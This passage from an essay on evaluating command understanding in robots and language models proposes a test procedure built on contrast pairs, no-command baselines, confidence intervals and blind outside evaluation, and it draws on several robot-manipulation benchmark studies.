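Every test in this section has a loophole, but I think the scores still provide some evidence about understanding. Language models do reasonably well on a huge variety of tasks that nobody prepared them for individually, which is evidence in their favour that SHRDLU never had.

Dennett's small town could pass as a great city only because the four items were known in advance. It would fail if the visitor could ask for any of ten thousand things. The same reasoning applies to special-purpose tricks. If a trick that works on one task has an even chance of working on each unrelated one, the chance that it works on twenty more is about one in a million. Winograd's audience saw many kinds of sentence but only one subject, so they could not use this argument.

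The calculation assumes that the tasks are unrelated and new to the model, and both assumptions are open to doubt. One very general method, such as copying the usual form of an answer, could work on thousands of tasks and still fail on the kiwi problem. The training text is also so large that outsiders seldom know whether it contains the tasks.

Tests built around unfamiliar tasks deal with the second doubt better. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out the rules and the aim by trying things. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 percent and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This is strong evidence that the model can learn something new, but only indirect evidence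 about whether it understands commands, since the games don't give any.

Success on a wide range of instructions mainly supports the claim that a machine will do the right thing across many wordings and settings, which obeying one order about a red block could not establish. It gives a user good reason to expect a sensible answer to a question that no test has included, but much less reason to expect the model to notice when the question leaves something out.

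## What should a test of command understanding include?

A test of command understanding should show whether a household robot will do what its buyer tells it, in her rooms and in her words. To do this, it must rule out the other ways a robot could succeed. Researchers have already tried most of the necessary parts separately. LUNAR's builders let geologists ask the questions, Minsky and Papert ruled out diagrams, special marks and hidden formats in their circuit-board task, and Morgan and colleagues replaced commands with other commands or random words. The table combines these parts into one procedure. Its costs are based on a test that starts with 100 commands.

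| Step | Error it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim, and where it applies, in advance | Widening the claim after a success or narrowing it after a failure | An hour of writing, and perhaps a claim to withdraw |
| Have outsiders write the commands | Treating chosen cases as typical | Someone must check for unclear or impossible commands |
| Use contrast pairs | Mistaking the scene's usual task for obedience | 100 more runs, in scenes that allow several actions |
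| Remove the command | Crediting the words with what the scene explains | 100 more runs |
| Vary wording, scene and subject separately | Missing brittleness, or misjudging its cause | 100 more runs for each change |
| Disclose all supports and human help | Counting people's work as the machine's | Little time, but builders may have to reveal trade secrets |
| Report every run | Showing only the best attempts | Storage, and some embarrassment |
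| Keep some commands secret | Rewarding practice on the test itself | Readers can't check the secret part, and someone must keep replacing it |
| Have an outside party run the test | Help from builders, deliberate or not | Staff, robots and travel |

The whole procedure takes 600 runs, or about 50 hours if each run takes five minutes, including putting the objects back. Testing a language model that works with files is much faster, because software can restore the files in seconds. A contrast pair for such a model might be "archive the March invoices" and "archive every invoice except March's".

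### Before the first run

The claim "our robot understands commands" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that the robot can bring any of 40 household items from a kitchen counter to a table, in kitchens it has never seen, without help, when asked in ordinary English. Anyone can compare the test's tasks with this claim, which makes it easier to judge the test's construct validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure). Researchers can *preregister* the test by publishing the claim, the number of runs and the pass mark before they start.

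What a test needs most depends on the claim it is meant to support. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, points out that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of different objects matters, however many runs there are. A hundred runs with the same five cups mainly provide evidence about those five cups.

Testers also need to check the commands that come from outsiders. They can show several people each command with a photograph of the scene and ask what each person would do. If the people agree, the command has a correct response. If they disagree, the command can stay in the test as an ambiguous one, and the best response is to ask a question or do nothing.

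### Changing only the command

Contrast pairs and the no-command baseline can give different impressions of the same model. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested three models that succeeded on 94 to 97 percent of ordinary LIBERO tasks. With the commands removed, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 69 percent, π0.5 on 52 percent and π0 on 18.5 percent. By that measure, π0 depended heavily on the words. But when given a command for a different task in the same scenes, π0 did the new task in fewer than 10 percent of trials and the old one in 45 percent. Perhaps a blank command disrupted π0's behavior, while almost any ordinary command triggered the usual movement.

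The researchers also recorded whether the gripper touched the object that the command named. π0.5 touched it in 31 percent of trials but completed the task in only 13 percent, so it often reached the right object and then failed to finish. Someone who looked only at the success rate would count those trials as misunderstandings.

A test should separate other changes in the same way. Fei and colleagues changed the arrangement of objects in two ways, by adding extra objects and by moving the one the robot had to pick up. Extra objects made little difference to several models, but moving the target caused a large drop in performance, probably because the models had learned where it usually stood. A single score for arrangement would have hidden this.

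### A worked example

Suppose an outside laboratory tests a robot arm in 100 scenes, each with six objects. In each scene, the laboratory gives the arm a command for the usual task, then no command, then a command that names a different object.

| Condition | What counts as success | Successes in 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual command | The usual task | 90 | 82.6–94.5% |
| No command | The usual task | 85 | 76.7–90.7% |
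| Command naming a different object | The new task | 12 | 7.0–19.8% |

The intervals allow for luck. They come from the Wilson formula, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot trials:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of successes, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 90 successes in 100 runs, this gives (0.919 ± 0.062)/1.038, or 82.6 to 94.5 percent. If the laboratory repeated the whole test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated would contain the robot's true success rate.

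The 90 successes show that the arm can find, grip and move the usual object in scenes like these. The builder could truthfully advertise that the robot succeeded on 90 percent of commands.

The arm succeeded in 85 of the 100 scenes without a command, so it seldom needed one. It succeeded in 90 with the command, which means it must have succeeded both with and without it in at least 75. The difference of five could easily be luck. Even if the command helped in five scenes and did harm in none, that result would be as likely by chance as five coin tosses all landing on the same side, which happens once in 16 attempts.

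The robot might still follow a command that conflicts with its habits, but it did so in only 12 scenes. A robot that chose one of the six objects at random and never dropped it would obey about 17 times in 100, which is within the interval for 12.

The laboratory could also count a scene as a success only if the robot obeyed both commands. The robot obeyed one command in 90 percent of the scenes and the other in 12 percent, so it would score between 2 and 12 percent on these contrast pairs. A buyer who saw only the 90 percent score on single commands would expect the robot to bring whatever she asked for, but it would usually bring the object it was used to bringing.

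The laboratory should check what happened in the other 88 scenes before drawing that conclusion. If the arm took the usual object in most of them, the command had little influence. If the arm reached for the named object but dropped it, the robot chose correctly and needs a better grip. The intervals also assume that the runs are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. If the 100 scenes were small variations on ten tables, the real uncertainty would be greater than the intervals show.

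In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test in simulation and got the opposite result. They trained π0.5 on tasks of the same kind, then tested it in 100 scenes with six objects each. It reached the named object in 74 scenes and lifted it in 48. When they named a different object in the same scenes, it reached that one in 72 and lifted it in 53. π0.5 does far worse than the invented robot on completed tasks, but it is much better at using the command.

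Zhao and colleagues also found a fault that contrast pairs can't reveal. When the command named something not in the scene, π0.5 lifted another object in 66 of the 100 scenes. With no command, it lifted something in 64. A test should therefore include commands that the robot shouldn't carry out. Since models like π0.5 output only movements and can't ask a question, keeping still should count as a pass.

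### How many runs are enough

Many robot experiments are too small to support the comparisons people make with them. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers on robot hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. Nine successes in ten trials is a 90 percent success rate, but the confidence interval runs from 60 to 98 percent. Even a robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20 may have a true success rate as low as 83 percent. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends publishing the number of runs along with the percentage.

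*Physical AI* calculates that it takes about 356 runs per system to reliably tell a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task to detect differences smaller than ten percentage points.

Testing whether a robot uses the command at all can take far fewer scenes. If the invented robot had succeeded in nine of ten scenes with the usual command and one of ten with the different one, the intervals would be 60 to 98 percent and 2 to 40 percent. These don't overlap, so a small laboratory that can't run enough scenes to rank robots could still find that one of them largely ignores commands.

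Researchers can also do fewer runs by checking the results as they come in and stopping once the answer is clear. They need to fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who stops whenever the numbers look good will find differences that don't exist. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one that also gives credit for partial progress. Partial credit makes it easier to tell which robot is more capable, but a test of understanding should still record separately whether the robot went for the right object.

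### Who places the objects

The person who runs a test can change the result by where they place the objects. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, had three kinds of tester run the same models on two tasks. Testers who had built the models got better results than the others because they watched where the robot succeeded and then placed the objects in similar positions, though the placement looked random. Testers who had only read the instructions got unstable results because they chose good or bad positions by chance. To make placement consistent, the team laid an old photograph of the scene over the live camera image and had the tester move the objects until the two matched.

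Builders can also reduce this bias by running tests without knowing which model is being tested. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes 1,800 real-world trials that the Toyota Research Institute ran this way on its own models, in random order. The team ran each model 50 times per task and condition. It aimed for tasks that the models would complete about half the time, since differences are hard to see when every model nearly always succeeds. After the trials, the team found an error in how it had prepared the training data, and reported it along with the results.

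In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) split the evaluation among seven universities that used the same type of robot. An evaluator arranged a scene, wrote a command and ran two models in turn without knowing which was which. The universities made 612 of these comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five models on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from pairs matched this full ranking better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did. However, Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to change only one thing at a time when evaluators choose their own scenes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises them for publishing no confidence intervals.

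Nguyen, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger version between 17 September and 28 October 2026, described in *RoboColosseum* (2026). They compared eight systems in 5,699 blind pairs of trials at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. Five of the systems were vision-language-action models, and three were general models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which controlled the robots as agents. Local evaluators invented tasks using whatever objects they had and wrote the commands. No system completed more than 13 percent of the tasks in any category, such as stacking or opening and closing things. Success fell from 30.7 percent on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest to 0.4 percent on the hardest.

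The low scores are probably closer to what a buyer would experience than a score of 95 percent on LIBERO. But they don't show how often the robots misunderstood, because each task had only one command and a robot could fail just by dropping something. The evaluation would test understanding better if each evaluator wrote a second command for the same scene.

A test can also be only partly independent of the models being tested. Several RoboColosseum researchers had helped to build MolmoAct2, which had the highest estimated score of the five vision-language-action models in all six categories. The evaluators did not know which model they were watching, so they could not have knowingly favoured it. But one of the robots used a set-up taken from MolmoAct2, which may have suited that model better than the others.

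### Secret commands and hidden people

*ManipulationNet* (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep commands secret while laboratories test robots on their own premises. The project, which involves the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sends every laboratory the same objects. One task is a physical blocks world, with 50 cubes in five colours and orders such as "Stack three blue cubes into a straight line". The laboratory receives the order only after the test has begun.

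The project's server registers each attempt as soon as the laboratory starts the software, and limits the number of attempts, so a team can't film twenty attempts and submit only the best. It also sends a one-time code that must appear in the video, which prevents the team from using an old recording. Judges from the project then score the video. These measures protect well against selection, but a camera pointed at the table would not show someone controlling the arm from the next room.

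RoboChallenge has the same weakness. Its users control the organisers' robots over the internet from their own computers, and Yakefu and colleagues admit that a user could secretly have a person do the work. They rely on users' honesty and encourage them to publish their models. Someone who needs more certainty has to run the model on a computer that its builders can't reach. When people help openly, the score can reflect it, as in an August 2026 robot-hand competition that gave autonomous performance double weight.

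When the model runs on its builder's computers, test commands are also hard to keep secret for long, because the builder receives every command and camera image and could add them to the next round of training. Secret commands are therefore safest to use only once, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

### When tests wear out

A test becomes less useful once builders start training for it. Atreya and colleagues thought this was less likely for robots while they still performed poorly, but RoboColosseum shows how much practice can change results. On one type of arm, π0.5 came last of the five vision-language-action models when strangers set the tasks. The researchers then gave each model 100 recordings of each of five known tasks, and π0.5 came first, succeeding 84 percent of the time on average. These tasks differed from the strangers' tasks and may have been easier. Still, a builder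 who knows the tasks in advance can evidently prepare for them with a few hundred recordings.

It can be hard to tell whether a model scores higher because it is better or because it has become fitted to the test. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that its model succeeded 33.6 percent of the time on 11 RoboChallenge tasks, compared with 12.7 percent for π0.5. The model may simply be better, but RoboChallenge reuses a fixed set of starting positions. Its organisers recognise that models could become fitted to these positions, although they had seen no sign of this in 2025. Running both models from new positions would help to settle the question.

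Some variations are unfair to a system whose builders never claimed it could handle them. A robot sold for sorting parcels doesn't need to handle the word "steeple". If the builders stated the domain in advance, testers can still try commands from outside it, but they should report those results separately, to show where the robot stops working. Strange wording can also be unfair, since many people would hesitate over Fei and colleagues' roundabout phrase for a stove.

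A *human baseline*, the score that people get on the same test, shows how much to expect of a machine. For a robot, the best comparison is a person who controls the same arm remotely, sees only its camera images and receives the same commands. If this operator also fails, the cause may be the arm, the cameras or the command. But if the operator succeeds on 95 of 100 commands and the model on only 12, the problem is the model. People should also take the contrast pairs and the ambiguous commands, because they too misread instructions and act out of habit.

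RoboColosseum contains something close to a human baseline. None of the models completed any of its five tasks for a humanoid robot, such as folding a towel or hanging up keys. To make the training recordings, people wearing a headset had already done each task 100 times with the same type of robot, so its body was evidently capable of them. But Nguyen and colleagues describe the recordings as high-quality, which suggests that they left out failed attempts. A human baseline would need to include how often the operators failed.
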